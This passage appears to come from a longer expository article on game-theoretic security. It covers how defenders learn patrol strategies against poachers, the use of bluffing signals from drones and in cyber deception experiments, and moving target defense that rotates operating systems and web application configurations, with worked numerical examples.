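| Just above 1/3 | River | Hills | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | River | Hills | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Just above 2/3 | Hills | Hills | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | Hills | Hills | 1 | 1 |

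With more targets the regions are many-sided shapes, and the candidates are their corners or points very close to them.

The defender then gives each candidate a weight and draws one with probability proportional to its weight. After each round she works out what every candidate, used or not, would have lost against the attacker who came, and lowers the weights of those that would have done badly. One simple rule halves a candidate's weight for each unit of loss. After six rounds of elephant poachers, p = 2/3 would have lost 2 in total, three other candidates 4 each, and the remaining two 6 each, so the chance of drawing p = 2/3 has risen from 17% to 53%.

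Drawing one candidate mix at random is different from playing the average of the candidates. If the rangers toss a coin between p = 0 and p = 1 and the poachers see which one they adopted, every attack succeeds, whereas half the attacks would fail if the rangers played p = 1/2. The poachers therefore need time to observe each mix before responding to it. Balcan and colleagues point out that one version of the method keeps the same mix for long stretches, which gives the poachers that time.

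For T rounds, n targets, k attacker types and payoffs between −1 and 1, they prove that the regret is at most of the order of

√(T n² k log(nk))

if the defender learns the type of each attacker. If she sees only which target he struck, the bound is of the order of

T^(2/3) n k log^(1/3)(nk).

Under the weaker feedback, she can't directly compute what other candidates would have lost. She divides the rounds into blocks and plays a test mix in a few randomly chosen rounds of each block. In the example, testing p = 1/2 reveals the poachers' type, because elephant poachers go to the river and antelope poachers go to the hills. At p = 0.2 both go to the river, so she learns nothing about their type. When no single mix separates all the types, she combines the results of up to k tests to estimate how often each response occurs. Each test requires watching only one target, and Balcan and colleagues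 note that this could suit wildlife patrols.

Learning is slower this way: cutting the average regret to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds under the second bound, compared with 100 times as many under the first. Even the first bound is weak for a real park. With three types of poacher and 23 squares, about as many as a PAWS patrol in Malaysia could reach, it falls to 0.1 per round only after about 670,000 rounds, ignoring its unstated constant. Actual regret may be much lower, but the bound guarantees little over a few years of patrols.

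The defender also needs the list of possible attacker types. Balcan and colleagues show this with a three-target game in which the defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes target 1 or 3, guarded or not, and nothing if he strikes target 2. She guards target 1 with probability p and target 3 otherwise. Each attacker strikes target 2 only if p lies in a particular interval. For the first attacker, the interval is either the lower or the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and for each later attacker it is one half of the previous interval. If a coin toss decides which half, she guesses correctly half the time and loses T/2 on average over T rounds. Some fixed value of p lies inside every interval and would have lost nothing, so her regret is T/2, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The number of possible types in this construction grows exponentially with T.

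### Questioning a single attacker

Learning is easier when the same attacker keeps coming back. Suppose one poacher values the river at 10 and the hills at 5, and the rangers know neither number. They patrol the river half the time and he strikes it, then three-quarters of the time and he moves to the hills. Next they can try five-eighths, and continue halving the range that contains the patrol rate at which he switches. Ten steps locate that rate, 2/3, to within a thousandth.

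Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala extended this idea to general Stackelberg games in 2009. The number of observations their method needs grows as a power of the number of the defender's pure strategies, which can be in the trillions in a security game. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, work with coverage probabilities instead, as ERASER does, so the number of observations depends on the number of targets. Their bound still grows as the 6.5th power of that number. They also assume that if the defender can induce an attack on a target at all, she can do so with a small margin to spare. Without that margin, she might never find the one exact mix that works.

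These methods eventually settle on one nearly optimal plan, whereas Balcan and colleagues' learner must keep adjusting to a changing sequence of attackers. Blum and colleagues consider learning by observation questionable against terrorists but reasonable against smugglers, whom poachers resemble.

### An attacker who trains the defender

All these methods assume that each attack reflects the attacker's true preferences. A patient attacker could mislead the defender by choosing worse targets for a while.

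Suppose a poacher values the river and the hills at 5 each, while the rangers would lose 10 from an attack at the river and 2 from one in the hills. Let p be the probability that the rangers patrol the river. If the poacher attacks according to his true values, they learn that he switches from the river to the hills at p = 1/2. They then patrol the river just over half the time, he attacks the hills, and they lose about 1 per round while he gains about 2.5. But he can instead act as if the river were worth five times as much as the hills and keep attacking it until p reaches 5/6. Once the rangers settle there, he attacks the hills and gains 4.17 per round, while they lose 1.67.

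By pretending to prize the river, the poacher collects about 24.2 instead of 27.5 over a ten-step search, and he makes up the difference in about two rounds under the new plan. A regret guarantee does not protect the rangers from this, because p = 5/6 is the best plan against the false preferences in their records.

It is also the maximin plan, which the rangers could have computed without observing the attacker. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that such manipulation normally has this result, so learning gains the defender nothing.

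One response is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy that sets her strategy for each type of attacker she might appear to face, as in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019). In the example, the rangers could announce that they will patrol the river slightly less than 5/6 of the time against a poacher who seems to prize it. A poacher who really does prize it would strike the river, and the rangers would lose about 1.67, the same as before. The impostor would also have to strike the river to keep up the pretense and would gain only 0.83, so he does better by being honest. If he struck the hills instead, the rangers would recognize the deception and could return to the even split.

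Milder lies are harder to deter. If the poacher pretends to switch at p = 0.7, the rangers lose about 3 by keeping him at the river but only 1.4 by letting him go to the hills. Gan, Xu and colleagues show that computing the best policy can be intractable, although the leader's best strategy is easy to compute when the follower is honest.

Another response is for the defender to react slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who values a gain one round later at only a fraction γ of a gain now. If the defender waits D rounds before using any observation, misleading her can gain him at most γ^D / (1 − γ) times the largest gain available in one round. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that factor is about 0.05, so he will not give up more than this to mislead her. With γ = 0.99, the same protection takes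 a delay of about 760 rounds. With a long enough delay, the attacker chooses almost as he would if only the current round mattered, and Haghtalab and colleagues design learners that tolerate the remaining errors. They also reduce the number of observations needed in a security game to roughly the number of targets.

Poachers probably have less reason to deceive than this theory assumes. A poacher who sets snares in bad places to mislead the rangers catches fewer animals himself, while all the poachers benefit if the patrols move. PAWS also updates its plan only every few months, which delays any change in the patrols. A single organized gang would be more dangerous, because it would keep whatever it gained by misleading the rangers.

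Delay works only against an attacker who values the future less than the present. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies players who choose their learning methods strategically. It constructs a game in which only one player knows all the payoffs, and the less informed player does not get her Stackelberg payoff in any pure-strategy equilibrium. Rangers facing such an opponent at the river might have to accept the maximin loss of 1.67, although they could have limited it to 1 if they had known his payoffs.

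## Drones and bluffs: when revealing information helps the defender

In South Africa, conservation teams fly drones with thermal cameras over national parks at night, when most poaching happens. If the operators see something suspicious, they can send nearby rangers and can also switch on the drone's lights to scare a poacher away. The lights look the same whether or not a ranger is near, so the operators can bluff. If they bluffed every time, poachers would learn to ignore the lights. The defender therefore has to decide both where to send rangers and how often to give a false warning.

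In the earlier games, any leak of the day's draw to the attacker hurt the defender. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) shows that she can gain by deliberately revealing some of it. In this game, the defender commits to both a mix of patrols and a rule for sending signals. The attacker knows both and picks a target. When he arrives, he cannot see whether a guard is present, but he receives a signal, updates his estimate of the chance that one is, and then attacks or leaves. If he leaves, both players get 0.

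### A warning that is usually false

Suppose a guard covers the target with probability 1/3. The attacker gets 2 for striking the target when it is unguarded and −3 when it is guarded. The defender gets −6 if the attacker strikes an unguarded target and 0 otherwise.

Without signals, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3. That is better than leaving, so he attacks, and the defender's expected payoff is −4.

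Now suppose she always warns when there is a guard, and also warns on three-quarters of the occasions when there is none.

| | Chance | Attacker's payoff if he attacks | Defender's payoff if he attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, warning | 1/3 | −3 | 0 |
| No guard, warning | 1/2 | 2 | −6 |
| No guard, no warning | 1/6 | 2 | −6 |

Three in five warnings are false, but an attacker who ignores them gains 1/2 × 2 and loses 1/3 × 3, for an expected payoff of zero. He breaks ties in the defender's favor, as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, so he leaves when warned. He attacks only when there is no warning, which happens with probability 1/6, so the defender expects −6 × 1/6 = −1 instead of −4.

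Honest warnings would not have helped the defender. If she warned only when there was a guard, the attacker would strike whenever he saw no warning, which is two-thirds of the time, and her expected payoff would still be −4. He would be better off because he would never get caught.

With the bluffs, the attacker's expected payoff is 1/6 × 2 = 1/3, the same as without signals. Xu and colleagues prove that the defender's best rule always leaves this payoff unchanged. The warnings stop attacks that would, on average, gain him nothing but harm her a lot. The researchers also show that she needs only two signals, one that leads him to attack and one that leads him to leave, because she can merge any two signals that produce the same response.

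The gain can be large when the defender is just short of deterring the attacker. In an example from the same paper, with numbers filled in, nine air marshals protect 20 equally valuable flights. Attacking a flight without a marshal gives the attacker 1 and the defender −2, while attacking a flight with one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. A tenth marshal would reduce the attacker's expected payoff to zero and keep him away. With nine he expects 0.1, so he attacks, and the defender expects −0.65. If the captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one and on 45 of every 55 flights that do not, the attacker gives up nine times in ten and the defender expects −0.2.

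### When the two sides want opposite things

The warnings don't help the defender if her payoffs at the single target are the exact opposite of the attacker's, −2 for an unguarded attack and 3 for a guarded one. She expects −1/3 without signals and −2 × 1/6, which is also −1/3, with the same warnings as before. The warnings still prevent some unguarded attacks, which raises her expected payoff by 1, but they also drive the attacker away when she would have caught him, which lowers it by 1. No other signaling rule does better, because the attacker can always ignore the signals and expect 1/3, and in a zero-sum game her payoff is the negative of his.

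Xu and colleagues give the exact condition for a gain. Write A for the attacker's payoffs and D for the defender's, with subscripts for a guarded and an unguarded target, and let

W = A_unguarded × D_guarded − A_guarded × D_unguarded.

After a warning that leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and leaving, the odds that there is a guard are A_unguarded to −A_guarded, or 2 to 3 in the example. W has the same sign as the defender's expected payoff from an attack at those odds. If W is negative, she prefers that he leave, and warnings help her whenever he would attack without them. In the first example W is 2 × 0 − 3 × 6 = −18, and in the zero-sum version it is 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0.

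If W is positive, the defender would rather be attacked, and signals help her when the attacker would otherwise stay away. Suppose the target is guarded half the time, the attacker's payoffs are unchanged, and the defender gets 6 for catching him and loses only 1 from an unguarded attack, perhaps because the target is a decoy. Without a signal, he expects −1/2 from attacking and stays away. She can signal that the target is open whenever it is, and also two-thirds of the time when it is guarded. When he sees this signal, he expects zero from attacking, so he is willing to attack, and she averages 1/3 × 6 − 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 instead of 0.

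### Why the attacker has to believe the rule

One time in six, there is no guard and the rule requires the defender to give no warning. Each time, she would like to break the rule because she knows that the attacker will strike and that a warning would stop him, but she has to keep to it.

If she were free to choose her message each time, she would warn whenever the target was unguarded. Even if she also warned every time there was a guard, two warnings in three would be false, and the attacker would expect 1/3 from ignoring them. He would attack every time, and she would be back at −4. In this example, the whole gain comes from the commitment. Economists also study signaling games without commitment. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick et al., 2017) describes these as games in which the receiver cannot verify the message and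 learns something from it only when the sender has a reason to reveal it.

Xu and colleagues argue that the defender will keep her word because an attacker who stops trusting the signals will ignore them. Their argument requires attackers to find out how often the warnings are true. A poacher who always runs from the lights never learns whether a ranger was there, so the evidence has to come from poachers who stay.

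Bluffing slightly too much also hurts the defender far more than bluffing slightly too little. If the chance of a false warning is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the attacker gains 0.02 on average by ignoring warnings, and the defender's expected loss rises from 1 to 4. If the chance is 0.45, he strictly prefers to leave when warned, and she loses 1.3. The lower chance also protects her if she has misjudged him, because he will still leave when warned if an unguarded target is worth up to about 2.2 to him instead of 2.

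The model also assumes that the attacker picks one target before he sees any signal. In the example, a missing warning means the target is certainly unguarded. If he could check six such targets, with independent draws at each, he would find at least one without a warning about two-thirds of the time, and the defender's expected loss would return to about 4. An attacker who can return every night without penalty can wait for a night without a warning, which takes six visits on average. Xu and colleagues leave open the case of an attacker who watches several targets.

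### Drones that miss people

A drone's camera can miss a poacher, and a poacher under trees may not see the drone's lights. *To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) adds both errors to the model, based on the researchers' work with Air Shepherd, a group that flies drones in South Africa. It leaves out false alarms because a person watching the video can check those.

Suppose the attacker in the single-target example misses 30% of the warning lights. He still obeys those he sees but attacks whenever he sees none, which now happens 42% of the time. The chance that he attacks an unguarded target is 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.32, so the defender's expected loss rises from 1 to 1.9.

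Missed detections do more harm if the defender's plan doesn't account for them. A plan that assumes a perfect camera never turns on the drone's lights or sends a ranger to check when the drone has detected nobody. A poacher who knows this can take the lights being off as a sign that he hasn't been detected. Bondi and colleagues' plan sometimes turns on the lights or sends a ranger even when the drone has detected nobody. This works because only the defender knows whether the drone has detected the poacher.

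They tested the plans in simulated parks with ten targets, one ranger and three drones. As the share of missed poachers rose from 0 to 90%, the defender's payoff fell by 12% with their plan and by 210% with the plan that ignored misses. Under the plan that ignored misses, the attacker's chosen target had a drone 68% of the time, compared with 19% under theirs, so he was seeking out places where the defender relied on a faulty camera. In a simulation based on poaching hotspots in a real park, with a 30% miss rate, ignoring the misses was worse than having no drones at all. An extra ranger helped less than extra drones at that miss rate but more at 80%.

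These attackers were simulated and perfectly rational. The detection software has been used on drones in South Africa, but Bondi and colleagues present the signaling plans as support for a possible future deployment. Later work has mostly looked for faster ways to compute such plans. In *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty*, Venugopal, Bondi and colleagues (2020) trained a program by trial and error to direct rangers and drones together, and the strategy it learned included strategic signaling. *Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (2022) improves plans by a process modeled on natural selection. In a sample game with 15 targets, the resulting plan tended to post rangers at well-connected places, where they could respond to more drones.

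### People who attack anyway

Researchers have tested warnings on people with an online game in which the player is an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers. Two security analysts each monitor one computer at a time. The player sees each computer's reward, penalty and chance of being monitored, picks one, may get a warning, and then attacks or withdraws. Under the rule of Xu and colleagues, players get a warning two-thirds of the time on average, and half of the warnings are false (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*). Players who always withdrew when warned would attack only a third of the time.

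Real players attacked much more often. *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (Cooney, Wang et al., 2019) pooled results from three versions of the warnings and found that players attacked after 72% of warnings in the second of four rounds. The defender still lost significantly less than with no warnings. Cranford and colleagues found that the warnings reduced attacks, but by less than the theory predicts.

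Ignoring these warnings is not really a mistake, because the rule sets the frequency of bluffs so that attacking after a warning has an average payoff of zero, the same as withdrawing. A player who enjoys a gamble has no reason to obey. The theory assumes that the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favor by withdrawing, but the players did not break it that way.

Cooney and colleagues tried giving fewer warnings while keeping the same proportion of false ones, so the defender sometimes gives no warning even when there is a guard. In the single-target example, cutting all warnings by a quarter would raise her expected loss from 1 to 1.75 against an attacker who heeds every warning. But if he ignores 70% of warnings under the original rule, her expected loss is 3.1, and the reduced rule is better if it gets him to ignore fewer than 60%.

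In the experiment, cutting the frequency of warnings by a quarter on every computer did better than the original rule over the whole game, but worse in the last round. The best rules used a model of past players' choices to set a different frequency for each computer. A rule that changed only the proportion of false warnings ended up warning more often, and the defender did worse than under the original rule. Withholding warnings has a drawback, because players attacked more than 96% of the time when they saw none.

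Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, tested unreliable warnings on 101 players. The game dropped 30% of scheduled warnings and added false ones 10% of the time when none was due, with a bluffing rate adjusted to allow for both errors. These players attacked less often than those in the earlier experiment, which had no errors. Unexpectedly, the drop came from how players responded to warnings. Those whom analysts had caught without a warning kept attacking when they saw none, but became more cautious when they saw one. The researchers suggest that because players had read in the instructions that a computer without a warning was always safe to attack, they remembered the loss as if there had been a warning. No human players faced the original bluffing rule with the same errors, so only a simulation supports the claim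 that the adjustment itself helped.

The players in these studies were online workers, and those in the 2023 experiment could earn a bonus of at most $4.50. Cranford and colleagues note that these workers lack the expertise and motivation of professional attackers, who might cope better with unreliable signals.

### Warnings, decoys and masks in computer networks

A defender can also give a warning before deciding what to guard. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) considers organizations that audit requests for sensitive data. The warning appears when somebody makes a request, before the auditor has randomly chosen which requests to audit, so it cannot reveal that choice. She has to decide whether to show the warning and how likely an audit will be afterward, taking into account the harm of discouraging honest users.

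Other defenders plant fakes on their networks. *The Moonraker Study* (2020), a controlled experiment on a virtual network, found that deception on individual machines was effective at stopping participants from completing a data theft task and left them more confused and surprised. This is evidence that deception can work on people who have not learned to expect it, whereas Xu and colleagues model attackers who know exactly how often the defender lies.

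*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a controlled experiment that comes closer to that situation. More than 130 professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, took part in a penetration test. Some networks contained decoys and others did not. Separately, the researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any. One group therefore faced a pure bluff, a warning about deception on a network with no decoys. This design can separate the effect of the decoys from the effect of announcing them, which is impossible when comparing only a network with secret decoys and an ordinary one.

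A defender can also disguise the configurations of real machines when an attacker scans the network. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* compared mathematically optimized disguises with random ones. Thirty people played the attacker, 15 against each. Those facing the optimized disguises appeared to launch more successful attacks, though the two groups' total scores did not differ. The sample is too small to show that optimizing hurts. But the researchers had previously tested the strategy only on simulated attackers that either knew exactly how the defender disguised machines or had fixed preferences, and real people fit neither description.

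## Rotating servers and operating systems: how shared vulnerabilities limit the gain

Rotating a server among configurations can change which exploits work against it, whereas disguising it changes only what an attacker sees. The gain from rotation depends on vulnerability overlap, the extent to which one exploit works against several configurations. If the same exploit breaks every configuration, rotating among them is no safer than using one.

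### How many exploits it takes to cover everything

Suppose the defender draws a configuration at random, and an attacker who knows the probabilities but not the draw launches one exploit. The attacker's chance of success is the total probability of the configurations that the exploit breaks. The defender chooses the probabilities to minimize the largest of these totals across the attacker's exploits. This minimum is the game value v, the attacker's chance of success per attempt when both sides play optimally.

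We can find v by solving a linear program. Let p_c be the probability of configuration c, and let y_c = p_c / v. No exploit may succeed with probability above v, so the y's of the configurations that any one exploit breaks add up to at most 1. The p's add up to 1, so the y's add up to 1/v. Minimizing v therefore means maximizing the sum of the y's.

The attacker has a matching problem. He gives each exploit a weight, which may be a fraction, so that for every configuration the weights of the exploits that break it add up to at least 1. Such a set of weights is a fractional cover. Let C be the smallest total weight that achieves one. If he picks each exploit with probability equal to its weight divided by C, he succeeds at least 1/C of the time whatever the defender draws, so v cannot be lower than 1/C. The duality theorem of linear programming says that the largest sum of y's equals the smallest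 total weight, so the defender can hold him to exactly that:

v = 1 / C.

If some configuration resists every exploit, no cover exists and v is zero, because the defender can simply use that one.

Three configurations show how much overlap matters.

| Exploits the attacker has | Smallest cover C | Defender's best mix of A, B and C | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each configuration | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
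| One for each pair | 1.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One for A and B, one for B and C | 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One that breaks all three | 1 | Any | 1 |

In the second row, the attacker would need two whole exploits to break everything, but giving each of the three exploits a weight of one half brings the total weight down to 3/2. In the third row, the defender does best to leave out B, which both exploits break. With A and C alone, the attacker's success rate is 1/2. Adding B and using all three equally raises it to 2/3. If a rule requires the defender to run B a fraction q of the time, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 + q)/2. Having B available does no harm if she is free to give it probability zero. A new configuration lowers v only if the attacker needs a larger cover to include it.

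Exploits can also differ in how much they are worth to the attacker. If exploit e is worth w_e, its weight in C is divided by w_e. Suppose one configuration is open to an exploit worth 10 and the other to an exploit worth 5. Then C is 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.3, and the attacker averages 1/C, or about 3.33. The defender runs the first configuration a third of the time and the second two-thirds. The game with one guard and two targets has the same numbers, because keeping a configuration offline protects it as a guard would.

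### Five operating systems on a testbed

Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, tested rotation against real exploits. Their program, Talent, moves a running application from one operating system to another without losing its state. They rotated an application among FreeBSD and four versions of Linux (Fedora, Gentoo, Debian and CentOS). It spent 40 to 60 seconds on each system before moving to a different one at random. One exploit worked only on Gentoo, and another worked only on Fedora and CentOS.

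Unlike the attacker in the covering argument, this one launches each exploit at every system in the pool, including idle ones, and whatever he breaks stays broken. The defender does not know which systems are vulnerable. If she did, she would run only Debian. The attacker is limited by how long he must keep control. An attacker who wants to crash a satellite may need a fixed period of uninterrupted control, whereas one who is copying data gains a little more with every minute.

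The researchers ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each pool size and found the results so odd that they suspected a mistake. Larger pools improved the attacker's chance of success when he needed control for between 60 and 120 seconds, but reduced it when he needed longer. With three vulnerable systems out of five, the application is on a vulnerable one 60% of the time. The next system must be one of the other four, two of which are vulnerable, so each further step halves the attacker's chance, to 30% for two vulnerable systems in a row, 15% for three and 7.5% for four. A short attack needs only one vulnerable system, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

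When the attacker can exploit three of the five systems and needs control for more than half of the total time, the defender can reduce the risk of losing by rotating through fewer systems. Okhravi and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering. A defender who rotates through all five is certain to lose, while one who picks two at random and alternates between them loses only if both are vulnerable, which happens 30% of the time. The risk does not rise or fall steadily with the number of systems in the rotation.

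| Systems in the rotation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker controls more than half the time | 60% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 100% |

Even numbers of systems do better because the defender survives a tie. If the attacker needed only half the time, rather than more than half, the figure for two systems would rise from 30% to 90%, so the defender would need to know the attacker's requirement precisely.

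Running three systems at once and taking a majority vote did not help against quick attacks either, because at least two of the three were vulnerable 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a single system. Wiping each idle system clean before its next turn was more effective. Even when the attacker kept relaunching his exploits, he could never keep control for longer than the 60 seconds the application could spend on one system.

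### Choosing systems that differ

Okhravi's group also asked which systems to rotate among. If one exploit is likely to work on both Fedora and CentOS, alternating between them offers little protection. In *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (2014), Carter, Okhravi and Riordan suggest that at each move the defender should assume the attacker has broken the current system and switch to the one least likely to share its flaw. They estimated this likelihood by using a program that detects copied code to compare the systems' kernels (the core of each system) and standard device drivers. A score of 1 means identical code.

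| | CentOS | Fedora | Debian | Gentoo | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CentOS | 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Fedora | 0.66 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Debian | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Gentoo | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.03 |
| FreeBSD | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 |

They then simulated an attacker who must hold the application through three consecutive periods. In each of 500 trials, one system drawn at random was vulnerable, and every other system was vulnerable with probability equal to its similarity score with that one. The plan that maximized dissimilarity settled into a fixed rotation of three systems, which by these scores are FreeBSD, Debian and Fedora. The attacker succeeded in 2% of trials against this rotation and in 79% against uniform random switching among all five. The rotation did better because it kept interrupting the attacker, even though the share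 of time spent on vulnerable systems was almost the same under both plans, 49% against 54%.

The scores are also enough to calculate how simpler plans would perform in the same simulation and how all the plans would perform against an attacker who needs only one period.

| Plan | Attacker needs one period | Attacker needs three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on FreeBSD | 23% | 23% |
| Alternate FreeBSD and Debian | 81% | 3% |
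| Rotate FreeBSD, Debian and Fedora | 98% | 2% |
| Switch uniformly among all five | 100% | 81% |

(The 81% in the last cell assumes unlimited time, while the simulated 79% covers 100 periods.) Against the quick attacker, the fixed choice is far better than any rotation. Against the slow one, nearly all the gain comes from alternating FreeBSD with any one of the Linux systems, and a third system adds about one percentage point. FreeBSD looks so safe partly because the simulation places the initial flaw on one of the four Linux systems 80% of the time, and the flaw rarely spreads to FreeBSD. A pool with four relatives of FreeBSD and one Linux system would have favored Linux.

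Carter and colleagues conclude that randomization "offers no benefit to system security in this case", since the attacker hits every system at once and doesn't need to guess which is running. Randomness also doesn't ensure diversity, because a uniform draw will eventually place similar systems next to each other. Their conclusion depends on that attacker, however. An attacker who has to choose a single exploit for each attempt could learn a fixed rotation and time the attack to match it.

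The similarity scores also do not predict well which systems the two real exploits broke. One exploit worked on Fedora and CentOS but not on Gentoo or Debian, although the scores put Fedora closest to Gentoo and CentOS closest to Debian. The other worked on Gentoo but not on Fedora. Two exploits are too few to dismiss the scores, and Carter and colleagues say that similar code does not translate directly into shared vulnerabilities. Still, whether two Linux versions share a vulnerability can depend more on a single patch that only one of them has than on the rest of their code.

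An attacker may also build new exploits in response to the defense. Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, model a population of attackers who choose the order in which to develop exploits for particular systems. Such an attacker could see that FreeBSD keeps interrupting his attack and develop an exploit for it. He would then need only a flaw common to Debian and Fedora, which are fairly alike, to keep control throughout the rotation.

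### Web applications with interchangeable parts

The same questions arise for the software that runs a website. For *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) built a web application that can run in Python or PHP, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. A converter translates the code and the data, so the defender has four configurations. Sengupta and colleagues criticize an earlier leader-follower model from the Lincoln Laboratory group, presented in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Determination for Dynamic Platform Defenses* (Carter, Riordan and Okhravi, 2014), for ignoring switching costs and the defender's uncertainty about who is attacking.

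The model is a Stackelberg game with several attacker types, and its solver extends DOBSS, the program used for the airport checkpoints. The attackers can exploit flaws published in the US National Vulnerability Database between January 2013 and August 2016.

| Attacker type | Skills (out of 10) | Chance of appearing | Usable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (a beginner using other people's tools) | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 15% | 34 |
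| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 35% | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 50% | 48 |

Payoffs come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which experts rate each published flaw. If an attack works on the configuration in use, the defender loses the flaw's impact score, which measures the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The attacker gains the flaw's base score, which also reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit. If the attack does not work, both get zero.

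Uniform switching gave the defender an average payoff of −5. The optimal mix gave −3.25 and used only the two PostgreSQL configurations, half the time each. The attackers' strongest options were against MySQL, so the solver dropped both MySQL configurations, just as the optimal mix in the three-configuration example drops B.

The covering bound shows why four configurations gain so little here. A flaw in PHP affects both PHP configurations, whichever database they use, and a flaw in Python affects the other two. Two exploits therefore cover all four configurations, and v is 1/2, the same as with two unrelated configurations. Adding layers does not help. An application with ten layers and two options in each has 1,024 configurations, but an attacker with an exploit for each option in any one layer still succeeds half the time. If every option has its own exploit, v is 1 divided by the number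 of options in the layer with the fewest.

Once the mix contains only PostgreSQL configurations, a database hacker who can exploit a flaw in PostgreSQL itself succeeds every time, even if the defender switches programming languages.

Fixing a flaw may therefore be worth about as much as improving the mix. Sengupta and colleagues searched the 287 flaws in their model for the one whose repair would help the defender most. Repairing it raised her payoff, after switching costs, by about 1, to −2.435. Two of the three attacker types would have used this flaw against the optimal mix. Repairing the best pair raised her payoff to −1.973. The search took about three minutes for single flaws and seven hours for pairs, so it would not scale to many repairs.

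### When the solver recommended uniform switching

The researchers' security experts rated the cost of each switch from 0 to 10, with 2 for changing only the language, 5 or 6 for changing only the database and 9 or 10 for changing both. The solver subtracts the average switching cost from the defender's expected payoff, after multiplying it by α, the weight the defender gives to that cost. In the original game, the two PostgreSQL configurations also have a low switching cost between them, so the same mix was best for every α from 0 to 1.

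The researchers then raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10. The solver still returned the PostgreSQL mix for α up to 0.3, but it returned uniform switching for α from 0.4 to 1.2. When α was close to 2, it returned alternation between the two MySQL configurations, which have the lowest switching cost and are the easiest to attack.

The middle recommendation is wrong under the paper's own cost formula. The even PostgreSQL mix changes configuration in half of all rounds at a cost of 10 per change, so it averages 5 per round. Uniform switching averages 5.25 and is less secure, so it is worse at every α. The solver approximates products of probabilities, and its cost estimates were evidently wrong. Sengupta and colleagues noticed that its plan scored below uniform switching even where the two plans were identical, and attributed this to the approximation.

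A fixed configuration can also beat uniform switching. It has no switching cost, and no flaw has an impact score above 10, so its score never falls below −10. Uniform switching scores below −10 once α exceeds about 0.95.

The researchers also varied the probability of each attacker type between zero and double its original value. Relative to the best achievable payoff, the average loss from using the wrong probabilities was 0.061 for the optimal mix and 0.88 for uniform switching. Wrong estimates for the database and mainstream hackers did not hurt the optimal mix, but underestimating the script kiddie's probability made it perform much worse.

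### Unknown flaws, borrowed scores and visible configurations

All these figures depend on the list of exploits. Adding an exploit can raise v but never lower it, so a defender who leaves out one the attacker has may underestimate v and choose the wrong mix. In the example where one exploit breaks A and B and another breaks B and C, the best mix uses only A and C. If the attacker also has a secret exploit that breaks A and C, he succeeds every time against that mix. He would succeed two-thirds of the time if she used A, B and C equally.

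A public database can't list secret flaws, and it may list many that no longer matter. Sengupta and colleagues exclude older flaws because updates make them irrelevant, but their date range still covers more than three and a half years. By August 2016, a well-maintained server should no longer have had a flaw published in 2014. A product may also have few known flaws because it is safe or because few people have examined it, and the solver's input doesn't distinguish the two cases.

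Severity scores are convenient payoffs because almost every published flaw has one, but they don't account for the target. The same database flaw gets the same score at a hospital and on a hobbyist's website. A wrong score distorts the mix just as a misjudged target value distorts a guard's schedule.

The 2017 study also seems to read the CVSS exploitability score backward. A high score means that a flaw is easy to exploit, and the paper's formula for the score is consistent with this. Yet the paper lets each attacker use only flaws whose score is no higher than his skill, stating that a higher score is tougher. The script kiddie, with a skill of 4, can therefore use only the flaws that are hardest to exploit. So the payoffs of −5 and −3.25 are better evidence that the method works than that PostgreSQL was the safer choice.

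A defender can avoid relying on borrowed scores by learning from what attackers do. *Adaptive moving target defense in web applications and networks using factored MDP* (2025) proposes a model that needs no attacker payoffs in advance and instead builds the attacker's real-time responses into the defender's decisions.

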